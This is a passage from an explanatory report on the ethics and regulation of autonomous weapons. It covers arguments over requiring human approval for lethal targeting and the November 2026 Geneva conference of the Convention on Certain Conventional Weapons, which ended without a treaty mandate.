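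The moral argument for human approval also depends on the officer exercising judgement. An officer who approves a name after a few seconds may be legally responsible for the death but have exercised little judgement. Anyone who demands human approval whatever the tests show therefore has reason to demand that the officer also have enough time and information, which makes the requirement harder to meet.

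The two sides disagree less about weapons that destroy only missiles and uncrewed drones. These targets carry no people, so the moral objection to killing by machine hardly applies, and there is so little time to respond that requiring human approval harms performance most. Identifying the target correctly is still essential, as the Patriot cases show.

### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its 128 member states met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference that many hoped would start negotiations on binding rules. Russia held up the opening day by disputing the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

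The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents were enough to block the mandate. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient. States instead told a group of government experts to draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and will decide only afterwards whether it should be legally binding.

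Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts all 98 as supporters, although Jurist describes the same states as supporting or open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) is closer to the critics' view.

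"Meaningful human control" leaves open many of the same questions as "appropriate levels of human judgment". The experts will have to decide whether a supervisor with a veto has enough control, and whether that depends on how much time the supervisor gets. UN guidance, as Jurist summarises it, defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets "without human intervention". This definition could be read to exclude a weapon whose supervisor can intervene, which the American directive explicitly includes. A ban based on the narrower reading would not cover management by exception.

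Test results played little visible part in the dispute, which was mainly about whether existing law is adequate. They could become more useful as the experts draft specific rules, for instance on the minimum time for a veto or the evidence a state must have before it uses a weapon near civilians. Until states agree on such rules, each government will decide how much testing is enough, subject to the law of war.
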